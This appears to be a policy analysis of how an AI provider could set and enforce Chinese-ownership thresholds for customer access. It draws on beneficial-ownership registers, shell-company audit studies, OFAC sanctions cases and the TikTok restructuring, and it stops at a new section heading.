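The six companies below all have Chinese shareholders and operate mainly outside China. The table counts ownership in steps, as OFAC does, and adds up all Chinese holdings, private and state-owned. The stakes are dated because they change.

| Company | Chinese stake | 25% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Cars, Sweden | Geely, about 79% (2024) | Refused | Refused |
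| Supercell, Finland | Tencent, 51.2% of a consortium with about 81% (2019) | Refused | Refused |
| Horse Powertrain, UK | Two Geely companies, 45% together (December 2024) | Refused | Served |
| Epic Games, US | Tencent, 40% (when it invested in 2012) | Refused | Served |
| Pirelli, Italy | Sinochem, about 37% (early 2025) | Refused | Served |
| Mercedes-Benz, Germany | BAIC, 9.98% (2021), and Li Shufu, 9.69% (2018) | Served | Served |

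Tencent's share of Supercell, which makes the mobile game *Clash of Clans*, depends on the counting method. In 2019, Tencent owned just over half of the consortium, which owned most of Supercell. The step-by-step count therefore attributes about 81% of Supercell to Tencent, while multiplying the two stakes gives about 42%. A provider using Anthropic's 2025 wording would have to choose a method before it could tell whether the ownership threshold excluded Supercell.

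An investor's ownership percentage depends on whether options to buy shares are counted. When Tencent invested in Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, it bought about 48% of the existing shares, or 40% of the company if employees' options were included. Both figures are below 50%, but an eight-point gap could easily put another company's figures on opposite sides of that threshold. Few ownership rules say whether to count options. Tencent's percentage should now be lower because later investors, including Sony and Disney, have bought new shares.

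Horse Powertrain is a London-based engine maker that Renault and Geely set up in May 2024 as an equal joint venture. Geely's stake would then have met a threshold of "50 percent or more" but not one of "more than 50%". In December 2024 the Saudi oil company Aramco bought 10%, reducing Renault and Geely to 45% each. After that, neither threshold would have covered Horse, although Geely was still one of its two largest owners and a major customer for its engines.

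Lowering the threshold from 50% to 25% adds Horse, Epic and Pirelli to the companies covered. Horse is the best reason to lower it, because if a frontier model helps its engineers design a better engine, Geely gains directly, both as a shareholder and as a carmaker.

The case for covering Epic is much weaker. Its founder, Tim Sweeney, controls the company, and in 2024 Tencent gave up its right to appoint directors after the Justice Department raised competition concerns. Tencent would still share in any extra profit, but it is hard to see how Beijing could use the stake to make Epic hand over data.

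Pirelli falls in between. Its largest shareholder, Sinochem, belongs to the Chinese state, which is about as close to Anthropic's concern as a minority stake can get. But in 2023 the Italian government used its powers over strategic companies to limit Sinochem's influence, including over the choice of chief executive. A provider could reasonably refuse Pirelli or serve it, depending on how much it trusts those limits to hold.

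So the lower threshold catches one company that probably belongs under the rule, one that probably does not, and one that is arguable. These three were chosen because they are well known, so they are a poor guide to the proportions among all customers. But they show that stakes of similar size can give their holders very different amounts of influence.

The 50% line has doubtful cases too. Volvo Cars is a listed Swedish company with its own management. Anthropic's coercion argument still applies, because Volvo's majority owner, Geely, can replace the board, but refusing Volvo also denies the model to a company with tens of thousands of employees in Europe. Refusals also cost the provider revenue. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the 2025 rule would affect revenue by "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today. A 25% line would cost more, though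 Anthropic has not said how much.

With a 20% line, the bottom of the range, a small change in ownership could exclude Mercedes-Benz if Chinese stakes are added together. Its two big Chinese shareholders, the state-owned carmaker BAIC and Geely's founder Li Shufu, together disclosed 19.67%. Chinese funds holding another 0.33% between them would be enough to exclude the whole company. The two shareholders' combined stake would also reach 20% if they kept their shares while Mercedes bought back and cancelled about 1.7% of its stock. Mercedes has bought back and cancelled shares since those disclosures, so the percentages may no longer be right.

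A lower threshold also makes it harder to clear innocent customers. Under a "50 percent or more" rule that adds stakes together, a provider can stop looking once it has found unrestricted owners for more than half of the shares. At 25% it has to account for more than 75%, and at 20% for more than 80%. This makes little difference for a start-up with four shareholders, but a listed company may have hundreds of thousands, many of them holding through banks and funds, and often cannot identify the owners of 80% of its shares. A rule-maker who wants a low threshold should therefore ignore very small holdings when adding stakes, or set a higher threshold for combined stakes, as the clean-energy tax law does.

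For a provider screening large numbers of customers, "50 percent or more" is the better default, with stakes from the same country added together and ownership chains assessed one link at a time. It covers equal joint ventures, and compliance staff and screening firms already know how to apply most of it. Lowering the threshold to 25% would cover Horse, but it would also cover Epic.

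## Finding out who owns a customer

Whatever ownership threshold a provider chooses, it has to find out who holds the customer's shares. The difficulty depends mostly on whether the owner is hiding. Alibaba's Singapore arm trades under Alibaba's name, so a junior employee with a search engine could identify its parent in a few minutes, but might spend a week researching Brightquay without coming across the name Longshan.

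Nearly all the research on hidden ownership is about companies like Brightquay, because it grew out of efforts to stop money laundering and corruption. It is a good guide to how well an ownership rule would work against an owner who plans to evade it, but not to how many Chinese-owned customers a provider could identify, since many of them do not hide their ownership.

### What a provider can check at sign-up

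The simplest check is to look at the customer's incorporation papers. Comparing Brightquay's certificate and registration number with Singapore's company register shows that the company exists, when it was formed and where its registered office is. The papers do not show who owns the company now, because shares can change hands after incorporation. In Delaware, the founding document does not have to name an owner.

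The provider could also require every business customer to name its ultimate parent, say where that parent has its headquarters, and list everyone who holds 10% or more of the shares. The sign-up forms for Claude described earlier include none of these questions. Adding them is probably the easiest improvement to make. An honest company can answer in five minutes, and if a company lies in its written answers, the provider has a clear reason to close the account later.

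Alibaba Group and Tencent both have their top company registered in the Cayman Islands, so if a form asked only where the parent was registered, a truthful answer would not reveal their ties to China.

If Brightquay listed its registered shareholders, the provider would see Palmgrove's name and could ask for that company's papers. Companies in the British Virgin Islands have a registered agent, who can issue a certificate naming the directors and shareholders. Longshan holds Palmgrove's shares in its own name, so an accurate certificate would name Longshan and end the search. If a second nominee held the shares for Longshan, the certificate would name that nominee and still be accurate, because it records the legal holder of the shares.

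Public registers let the provider check these answers without relying on the customer. A shareholder register lists the legal holders, including nominees. A beneficial-ownership register is supposed to list the beneficial owners, usually people with more than 25%. That sounds like what an ownership rule needs, but the fit is imperfect:

- **Small stakes disappear.** If five unrelated people in Shenzhen each owned 20% of a company, it would be entirely Chinese-owned and might have no beneficial owner to report.
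- **Widely held parents have no single owner.** No individual holds a quarter of Tencent's shares, so a search for the person behind a Tencent subsidiary may produce a senior manager's name or nothing.
- **The companies in between may be missing.** A register might name Mr Shen but not Longshan, although Anthropic's 2025 wording was about companies with headquarters in unsupported regions.

Commercial databases such as Moody's Orbis combine company registers, annual reports and stock-exchange filings from many countries into ownership trees. A provider can automatically submit a customer's name and get back a likely parent, so these databases are the only practical tool for checking thousands of customers a week. But they rely heavily on public filings. If the British Virgin Islands does not publish Palmgrove's shareholders, the tree will normally stop at Palmgrove. The databases also miss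 some companies entirely. In a 2020 OECD paper, Matej Bajgar and colleagues found that the firms in Orbis were larger and older than firms in general, so a 40-person software company is more likely to be missing than a large one.

Some companies also have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code used in financial markets. The code's free public record can name the company's direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies whose accounts include its results. The record suits an ownership rule better than a beneficial-ownership register because it names companies. But many small firms never need a code, and a company that has one can decline to name its parent on certain grounds, including confidentiality.

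| Check | Alibaba's Singapore arm | Brightquay |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers | A Singapore company | A Singapore company |
| Asking the customer | Alibaba, unless it lies | Longshan only if Brightquay chooses to name it |
| Singapore's shareholder records | Its direct shareholder | The founders, Ms Lim and Palmgrove |
| Commercial database | Alibaba Group | Usually stops at Palmgrove |

### What the registers offer in 2026

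Ten years ago, campaigners hoped public registers would soon make it easy to find out who owns a company. Since then, the United States has abandoned most of its register and the EU has restricted access to its registers, while the UK has kept its register open and started checking identities.

| Place | Shareholders | Beneficial owners |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, US | Not public | US companies no longer report them |
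| EU | Varies by country | Visible to people with a "legitimate interest"; a few countries go further |
| UK | Public and free | Public and free, with identity checks since November 2025 |
| Singapore | Public for a small fee | Authorities only |
| Hong Kong | Public for a small fee | Law enforcement only |

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal database of beneficial owners. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) suspended the reporting requirement for American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already filed, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would spare millions of law-abiding business owners a burden without compromising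 national security.

Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state may still have to report their owners. The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. If Longshan registered itself in California, it might have to report Mr Shen. If it instead set up a wholly owned company in Delaware, that company would count as American and would not have to report anyone. This is backwards for an ownership rule, because it exempts the company whose Chinese ownership is less obvious.

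AI providers lost little, since the database was never open to them, but investigators lost more. If a provider reported a suspicious Delaware customer to the government, officials could once have looked up the company's declared owners. Now they would have to get the names from the company, its bank or whoever set it up.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that giving the general public access to beneficial-ownership data interfered too much with privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days. A 2024 directive restored access for people who can show a legitimate interest, and gave member states until July 2026 to arrange it. Journalists and anti-corruption groups qualify, and so can a business that is about to deal with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering or terrorist financing. A model provider could apply on that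 basis, but wanting to keep a frontier model away from a Chinese competitor may not qualify.

The UK's register is the most useful for a provider. Anyone can search it online, and it lists people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or control it in other ways. If Brightquay were British, Mr Shen should appear on the register, because UK law counts shares held through foreign holding companies when one person has a majority at each step. The entry would give his nationality and country of residence, but it would not have to mention Palmgrove or Longshan.

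Singapore matters more for AI access because so many Chinese companies set up there. A provider can buy a company's profile from the government registry for a few dollars and see its shareholders. Companies must also report who controls them, but only public agencies can read that information. Since June 2025, Singapore has required companies to tell the registry which shareholders are nominees. The registry publishes their nominee status but not whom they act for. If Brightquay complied, its profile would mark Ms Lim as a nominee. This is a useful warning sign, although many nominees act for ordinary reasons.

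Hong Kong works in a similar way. Anyone can see shareholders' names for a fee, but a company keeps its own list of controllers and has to show it only to law enforcement. A provider that treats Hong Kong like mainland China already excludes companies based there, so the restricted access to that list matters more for Hong Kong holding companies whose real headquarters are elsewhere.

### How reliable the entries are

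A public register can still be wrong. For years the UK accepted what companies filed without asking for proof. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions an owner listed as "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven", and another called "Mr XXXXXX".

The UK's identity checks should remove entries like these. The checks became compulsory for new directors and owners in November 2025, and existing ones had about a year to comply. But they only confirm that a person exists and is using their own name, not that the person owns the company. If Ms Lim declared herself the owner of a British company that belonged to Longshan, she would pass the check with her own passport.

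Owners can also stay hidden without lying. Since 2022 the UK has required overseas companies that hold British property to name their beneficial owners on a separate register. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), by Arun Advani and colleagues, found that the public still could not see essential information about the owners of about 70% of the roughly 150,000 properties in England and Wales held through overseas companies. Most of the gaps came from how the law was written, including its treatment of trusts, and not from companies breaking it. The government has since let people apply for some of the trust information.

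That figure should not be applied to AI customers, because people who buy British property through an offshore company are unusually likely to want privacy, and most software companies aren't owned through offshore companies. But an AI customer's owner who has a competent lawyer may likewise be able to obey a disclosure law without being identified.

*The Puppet Masters* (2011), a review by the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, examined 213 known cases of large-scale corruption and found that 150 involved at least one company, trust or similar vehicle that helped to hide the owner. So people with something to hide commonly use shell companies, but most shell companies are innocent. A provider that refused every customer with a parent in the British Virgin Islands would turn away many innocent companies to catch a few like Brightquay.

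### Buying an untraceable company

Public cases are a biased sample because they involve people who got caught. To avoid this problem, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tried to buy untraceable companies themselves. For *Global Shell Games*, they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Each email asked what a company would cost, and nearly all versions also asked which identity documents the firm needed.

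The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments that sets international standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner. The researchers counted a firm's reply as compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, partially compliant if it asked for an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it offered a company without asking for any ID.

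Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Most emails got no answer or a refusal. On average, a buyer had to send about 12 emails to get an offer of an untraceable company in the international sample, and about 11 in a separate American sample. A corporate group that wants to hide a subsidiary could send that many in an afternoon.

The researchers also randomly varied the emails to see what made firms more careful. The ordinary customer came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer came from a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other emails came from ordinary customers but mentioned the FATF rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra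 for confidentiality. The percentages below are shares of all emails sent in the international sample.

| Email | Sent | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| FATF rule mentioned | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
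| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

Customers who posed an obvious corruption risk were offered a company without ID about as often as ordinary customers, and firms were less likely to ask them for certified ID. Fewer firms offered a company without ID to customers who posed a terrorism risk, mainly because fewer replied. Among those that replied, 13% made the offer to the terrorism-risk customer, compared with 16% for the ordinary customer. So worried firms tended to ignore the email, and those that answered asked roughly the same questions as usual.

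The main difficulty with these results is interpreting the firms' silence. If firms stay silent because they are suspicious, the system works better than the replies suggest. The researchers sent a harmless follow-up to firms that had never answered, and over 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence was not caution. But some of it must have been, because the emails were assigned at random and firms still ignored the terrorism-risk customer more often than the ordinary one, by 13 percentage points.

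Neither telling firms about the rule nor mentioning FATF penalties measurably changed how often they broke it. In the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, reduced offers without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. Firms seem to respond more to an enforcer they might face than to a distant body that sets standards.

Contrary to the usual reputations, untraceable companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens. A buyer needed about 25 emails on average to get one in a tax haven, 12 in a developing country and 8 in a rich one. The British Virgin Islands, Hong Kong and Singapore all did better than the United States and the UK. Of the 1,722 firms in the American sample, 10 asked for certified ID. *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article by Allred, Findley and colleagues covering 1,639 firms in 176 countries, also found that firms in the rich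 countries of the OECD followed the rules less than others did. An American shell company might therefore have hidden Longshan better than Palmgrove does, and the Treasury's exemption makes that option more attractive.

These emails went out in 2010 and 2011, before many governments tightened their laws. The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Findley and colleagues reported that the share of emails that produced an offer without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that produced a request for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. They were cautious about calling this a decline because the second round used a different and larger pool of firms, but the figures show no clear improvement.

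### Whether banks do better

An AI provider might hope that a bank has already checked who owns a customer. US banks must still identify and verify a company's beneficial owners when it first opens an account, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). Banks also have trained compliance staff and face large fines, so they should be better at checking ownership than the firms that sell shell companies.

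The same three researchers also tested banks. They legally set up companies in places with different reputations, including New Zealand, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, and added a trust in Pakistan. They then requested corporate accounts from about 5,000 banks around the world, approaching each bank three times. They varied the company's country, the text of the email and the stated turnover, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. An early version of the study (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2021, in *Behavioral Institutionalism*) reports 3,532 replies to 15,563 requests, or 22.7%.

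Banks barely distinguished between risky and harmless companies in whether they replied, offered an account or identified the owner. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, found that the amount of money on offer made just as little difference. That counts against the idea that banks knowingly accept risky customers for profit, since a bank seeking profit should have preferred the richer company. The researchers suggest that banks follow fixed routines that leave little room for judging one customer differently from another.

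The 2021 draft reports that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's owner, so a document from the person writing the email would have been enough. Anthropic asks one person for a photo ID in its business check, which has the same weakness.

An AI provider can learn only a limited amount from these experiments. None of the invented customers was a Chinese group trying to buy technology through a subsidiary, so the percentages do not predict how many such groups would succeed. The emails also tested only the first contact, and some banks might have become stricter before opening an account. Better compliance by the firms that sell shell companies would not help a provider much either. If Palmgrove's agent held a certified copy of Mr Shen's passport, the copy would be kept on file in the British Virgin Islands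 for the police, and Anthropic would have no right to see it.

The finding about routines is more useful. If trained bank staff do not reliably apply extra scrutiny to risky customers, a provider should not expect its sales staff to notice which customers need an ownership check. It would do better to routinely ask every business about its ultimate parent before giving it access.

### Open subsidiaries and hidden ones

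For openly held subsidiaries, that question and a commercial database would probably be enough. The Singapore arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all belong to listed groups that publish annual reports. A provider can identify these subsidiaries, so serving them is a choice. Some cases, such as Supercell, take more reading, but the information is public.

Hidden subsidiaries call for a different approach, because a provider cannot force a registry in the British Virgin Islands to open its files. Under a "50 percent or more" rule, the provider could instead refuse any company that does not show that unrestricted owners hold more than half of its shares. Brightquay's founders hold only 25%, so the company would also have to show that unrestricted owners are behind either Palmgrove or nearly all of the remaining shares.

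This moves the work from the provider to the customer, who has the information. It would stop an owner who relies on not being asked. An owner prepared to lie could still invent a friendly Malaysian investor behind Palmgrove, and the provider might not detect the lie. But the owner would now need forged documents or another willing nominee, and more people could reveal the scheme.

The same demand would hurt some innocent companies. A start-up might have sold 60% of its shares to venture capital funds whose own investors are confidential. The provider could accept a signed statement from the fund managers about where their investors and decision-makers are, but it would be relying on their honesty. It could reasonably ask for full documents only from customers who spend heavily or want the most capable models, and accept a simple declaration from the rest. But a careful evader could then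 avoid the request for documents by keeping its spending low or spreading its use over several companies.

A check at sign-up also goes out of date. Until February 2026, US banks had to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account. Now they must do so only when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information or their own risk procedures require it, according to Orrick. FinCEN proposed in November to add this change to its permanent rules, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

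An AI provider could copy the banks' approach, but it would need some way to learn when a customer's ownership changes. A commercial database might alert it when a listed company buys one of its customers. But if Brightquay's founders had owned the whole company when it signed up and sold 75% to Palmgrove and Ms Lim a month later, the provider probably wouldn't find out unless its terms required Brightquay to report the sale.

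## Owners who sell down or move headquarters

Owners can see from a published threshold exactly how much they have to sell. Longshan holds 75% of Brightquay, so it could sell 26% of the company and keep 49%. Or it could keep every share and move its own head office from Shenzhen to Singapore. Either step would take Brightquay outside the 50% test in Anthropic's 2025 wording.

If Longshan really gives up control, the rule has worked, and Anthropic has little reason to keep refusing Brightquay. But the share register would look much the same after a real sale as after a sale to a cousin of Mr Shen who votes as Mr Shen tells him. Ownership rules for AI services date only from 2025, so the best evidence on how owners respond comes from sanctions.

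### En+ and Rusal

On 6 April 2018 OFAC sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. It also sanctioned En+, a holding company of which he owned about 70%, and Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer, which En+ controlled. Aluminium prices rose sharply, and Rusal's subsidiaries in Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and elsewhere faced closure until OFAC granted them temporary exemptions. The companies negotiated their removal from the sanctions list over the next eight months.

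OFAC had listed En+ by name, so reducing Deripaska's stake below 50% would not have automatically lifted the sanctions on the company. This gave the Treasury leverage in negotiations. It has much less leverage over a company that is sanctioned only because of the size of its owner's stake, since the owner can sell shares. The Moscow Times' *Lessons Learned From Deripaska's Sanctions Deal* (2019), an opinion article, describes how Swiss firms linked to Viktor Vekselberg, another sanctioned businessman, quickly escaped the worst effects of sanctions when he reduced his stake and two existing partners increased theirs.

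The U.S. Treasury (2018) described the En+ deal in a letter to Congress. Deripaska's stake would fall to 44.95%, and he would get no cash for the shares he gave up. VTB, a Russian state bank, would take a block of shares he had pledged as loan collateral. Glencore, a Swiss commodities trader, would swap its shares in Rusal for shares in En+. Deripaska would donate another block to a charitable foundation.

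Cutting Deripaska's stake in En+ to 44.95% would have changed little on its own. VTB answered to the Kremlin, and Glencore was a long-standing partner of Rusal. According to The Moscow Times, Deripaska's former wife and her father held 6.78% of En+, and a charity he had founded held 3.22%. Adding his own shares brings the total to 54.95%. Even without theirs, his 44.95% would win any shareholder vote in which less than about 90% of the shares were voted. The Treasury therefore added a condition for each of the main ways he might have kept control or profited from it.

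| What Deripaska might have done | The Treasury's condition |
|---|---|
| Vote his whole 44.95% | He votes at most 35%, and a trust votes the rest the way most other shareholders vote |
| Rely on relatives and associates | Independent third parties vote their shares |
| Rely on VTB | An independent third party votes the shares VTB took over from him |
| Fill the board | He nominates at most 4 of the 12 directors, and OFAC vets the board |
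| Make side agreements | He and En+ promise not to make any that give him a controlling influence |
| Buy shares back | His stake cannot rise above 44.95% |
| Collect the profits | His dividends go into a blocked account |

En+ also had to certify every month that it was keeping to the terms, send OFAC its board minutes, and report planned changes to its directors or shareholders. OFAC could put the companies back on the list if they broke the agreement.

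OFAC lifted the sanctions on the companies on 27 January 2019 but kept Deripaska on the list. Fortune (2019) reported that most House Republicans had voted with the Democrats to keep the sanctions, although the attempt had already failed in the Senate.

Much of the criticism concerned shareholders who might side with Deripaska voluntarily. *Questions linger over Deripaska's Rusal influence after U.S. deal* (Devitt and Mohammed, 2019) reports that Glencore had 10.55% of the votes and VTB still had 7.35%, which comes to 52.9% when added to Deripaska's 35%. A Treasury spokesman said that OFAC would uncover any such coalition and reimpose sanctions. But OFAC would depend heavily on the companies' own reports, and Elizabeth Rosenberg, a former Treasury official, doubted that it had enough staff to follow up. Senator Mark Warner saw potential conflicts of interest in the new structure, in which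 one of the trustees was a Jersey law firm that had worked for Deripaska for years. *U.S. Sanctions Relief* (Nephew, 2019) describes the agreement as mostly sound on technical grounds but questions the Trump administration's commitment to enforcing sanctions against Russia.

Deripaska has stayed within the limits on paper. He held 44.95% of En+ Group's shares and 35% of the votes at the end of 2025, according to the company's annual report. These figures don't show whether the managers he hired still follow his advice. A source close to En+ told Devitt and Mohammed in 2019 that the company was not pretending he had left the business completely.

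He also still owns the shares, which were worth about 130 billion roubles at the end of 2025. The deal therefore reduced his control more than his wealth. If a Chinese owner of an AI customer sold down on the same terms, that would largely address Anthropic's worry about coercion, but it would do much less to address Chris McGuire's objection, since the owner would keep 45% of any gains.

### Shares passed to relatives and trusts

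An owner who passes shares to a relative may lose nothing, unlike one who sells them to a stranger. OFAC sanctioned Suleiman Kerimov, another Russian billionaire, on the same day as Deripaska. Kerimov's main asset, the gold miner Polyus, escaped sanctions because his son formally held the shares, according to The Moscow Times.

Two American investment firms later paid large sums for dealing with Kerimov's money. According to OFAC (2025), managers of GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, visited his estate in France in 2016 and persuaded him to invest $20 million in an American company. The money came through Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey entity that Kerimov did not own on paper. From then on, GVA dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev.

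After the 2018 sanctions, GVA asked for a legal opinion, which concluded that Prosperity was not blocked because nobody on OFAC's list nominally owned half of it, but warned GVA not to involve Kerimov in any sale, even indirectly. GVA still consulted Kerimov's nephew, and tried three times to sell the investment or distribute its shares. By April 2021 the investment was worth as much as $436 million.

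Prosperity ultimately belonged to Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust set up in 2017. OFAC blocked the trust in June 2022, when it held about $1.3 billion, after concluding that Kerimov still had an interest in it. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the legal maximum, including about $2 million for failing to answer a subpoena fully and on time. OFAC warned other firms against relying on "formalistic ownership arrangements" without considering who controls or influences an investment.

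IPI Partners, a Chicago firm that buys, builds and runs data centres, took more precautions. It had accepted a $50 million commitment from another company under the same trust. After OFAC sanctioned Kerimov, IPI consulted sanctions lawyers, ran the names in its documents through screening software, and obtained a written statement that no sanctioned person had a beneficial interest in the investment. The lawyers applied the 50% test and saw no need to block the account.

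However, a senior member of IPI's investment committee had met Kerimov at his estate in Nice and knew that the nephew represented him. IPI did not tell its lawyers this. According to OFAC (2025), IPI agreed in December 2025 to pay $11,485,352 because of 51 payments to or from the investor.

A model provider that relied on screening software and a signed declaration could easily make IPI's mistake. One of IPI's own people knew the decisive fact, which was not in any ownership document. A provider should therefore have its sales staff pass on what they learn about large customers to whoever checks ownership. If a manager in Shenzhen negotiates Brightquay's contract, the provider has good reason to doubt a register that lists Longshan's stake as only 45%.

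OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion*, published on 31 March 2026, describes a sham transaction as one in which a blocked person gives up property on paper but keeps an interest in it. In one example, Vladimir Potanin, one of the richest people in Russia, transferred a Cyprus company, Sentimare, to four Liechtenstein foundations, each for the benefit of one of his four young children. A search only for Potanin's name among the new owners would have found nothing. The US government sanctioned Sentimare and the foundations by name in June 2024, saying that Potanin controlled them.

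The guidance lists warning signs, none of which settles the question alone:

- The price is not one that unrelated parties would agree.
- The new owner is a relative or close associate, or knows little about the business.
- The transfer has no clear business purpose, or happened shortly before or after the sanctions.
- The structure is needlessly complex and runs through places with little connection to the property.
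- The former owner is still involved, or people give evasive answers about it.

The guidance does not have the force of law. OFAC describes it as a supplement to the 50 Percent Rule that helps businesses decide whether a sale really happened. It makes sham transfers riskier but makes the rule less predictable for honest businesses. The law firm Paul, Weiss observes in *OFAC Issues Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* that the GVA and IPI cases left sanctions lawyers uncertain about how OFAC views its threshold.

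### How common restructuring is

OFAC's rule gives sanctioned owners a clear incentive to drop majority control, as Financial Advisor's *Russian Billionaires Reshape Their Fortunes While They Can* puts it. There is some evidence on how many do.

Elena Shvetsova, a researcher at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, studied what the 125 Russians on the 2024 *Forbes* billionaires list did between February 2022 and January 2025. Of those under the toughest sanctions, 62% transferred assets to affiliated people, compared with 15% of those not sanctioned, according to Russia.Post's *Study Explores How Russian Billionaires Have Navigated Sanctions* (2026).

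Sanctions probably do not explain all of this large gap. Western governments tended to sanction the richest billionaires, who often depended on foreign markets and might have restructured more even without sanctions. Shvetsova accepts that sanctions were not the only cause. The figures also do not separate sham transfers from genuine ones.

In the University of Mannheim's *Updated Working Paper*, business-school researchers Gallemore, Kim, Olbert and Taghaddosinejad found that the global networks of companies linked to Russian oligarchs stayed largely stable despite sanctions, with some added use of tax havens. One would expect this if the oligarchs changed the listed owners and left the businesses alone. A simpler possible explanation is that sanctions did not affect most of these companies much.

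Some owners clearly restructure around a threshold, but neither finding shows how many sell only just enough to fall below it. If many did, there would be unusually many stakes just below 50% and unusually few just above it. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for sanctions or for AI access. Such a test would be hard to do with public registers because some of them, including the UK's, record stakes in broad bands.

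### TikTok at 19.9%

When TikTok's American business moved into a new joint venture in January 2026, its Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept 19.9%, just under the 20% threshold in the 2024 law. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took 15% each, and other investors hold the rest.

ByteDance chose its stake to fit the threshold, but it did give up about four-fifths of the venture to investors with their own money at stake. The dispute is mostly about what ByteDance kept besides shares. Congress anticipated this problem, so the law also requires the President to determine that a sale ends any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. President Trump approved the arrangement in September 2025, although ByteDance was to license its algorithm to the venture and keep parts of the American business, such as advertising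 and online shopping.

As with En+, the ownership percentage was the easy condition to check. Anthropic's 50% test would not exclude the TikTok venture, and ByteDance's stake alone gives little reason to refuse it. A provider worried about ByteDance would learn more by asking whether the venture's engineers share code with their former colleagues in Beijing.

### Moving the head office

Moving a head office takes money, visas and some staff willing to relocate, but the owner keeps all the shares. If Longshan moved to Singapore, Mr Shen could still own 80% of it and control Brightquay through Palmgrove. No company in the chain would have its headquarters in China any more, so the 50% test in Anthropic's 2025 wording would not apply. The policy in force since November 2026 seems to count people as well as companies, so Mr Shen's ownership would still matter. If the policy goes by where people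 live, he could avoid the restriction by moving too.

Manus is the best-known AI company to make such a move. In March 2025 its Chinese founders released an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. One founder, Ji Yichao, said the agent ran partly on Claude, so access to American models mattered to the business from the start. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut many of its jobs in China. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and said that no Chinese ownership would remain after the deal. China blocked the sale in April 2026.

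Manus's move to Singapore was real by ordinary business standards, since senior staff went with the company. A rule based on headquarters would have treated Manus as Singaporean, yet the Chinese government could still obstruct its sale to an American buyer. The case fits Anthropic's argument about coercion, but it can also count as evidence against it, because a government confident of its control over Manus would have had less reason to intervene. Either way, moving the head office did not determine which government could give the company orders.

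A rule-maker can at least prevent companies from escaping the rule by moving only on paper, by defining headquarters as the place where senior managers work and make decisions, whatever the registered address. Longshan would then have to move its management, which costs much more than renting an office. The rule could also treat a company as based in its old location for perhaps two years after a move, unless the company can show that its managers, main research staff and controlling owners have all left.

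A waiting period would be hard on founders who have left China for good, some of whom may have left to avoid answering to its government. A provider should let them prove their case before the period ends, particularly since a frontier model may be much less valuable to a start-up two years later.

### Telling a real sale from one on paper

Suppose Longshan sells 30% of Brightquay and reports that its stake has fallen from 75% to 45%. The buyer could be a Japanese software group or Mr Shen's cousin in Toronto. The reported stake would be 45% either way, so the provider has to ask about the terms of the sale.

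| What to ask | Japanese software group | Mr Shen's cousin |
|---|---|---|
| How did the parties set the price? | Several buyers made bids | Longshan named a token sum |
| Where did the money come from? | The group's own funds | A loan from Longshan |
| Can Longshan get the shares back? | No | Yes, at the same price |
| Who decides how to vote them? | The group | Longshan, by private agreement |
| What changed at Brightquay? | Two new directors, and less work for Longshan | Nothing |

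Some of the cousin's answers could have innocent explanations on their own, since relatives lend each other money and sellers sometimes keep a right to buy shares back. All five together would leave little doubt that Longshan still owned the shares in practice.

A provider is in a fairly strong position when a customer it has refused wants to return. It can ask for the sale contract and proof of payment, and require the customer to report later changes in ownership, much as the Treasury did with En+. Vetting directors and reading board minutes would be excessive for most software customers, but a provider might consider it for a very large one.

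The provider has no such advantage if Longshan sells before Brightquay first applies. The provider then sees a new customer with a 45% Chinese shareholder and has no reason to suspect that the stake was recently 75%. A question on the sign-up form about changes of ownership in the past two years would reveal some of these sales.

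## Control without a majority of the shares

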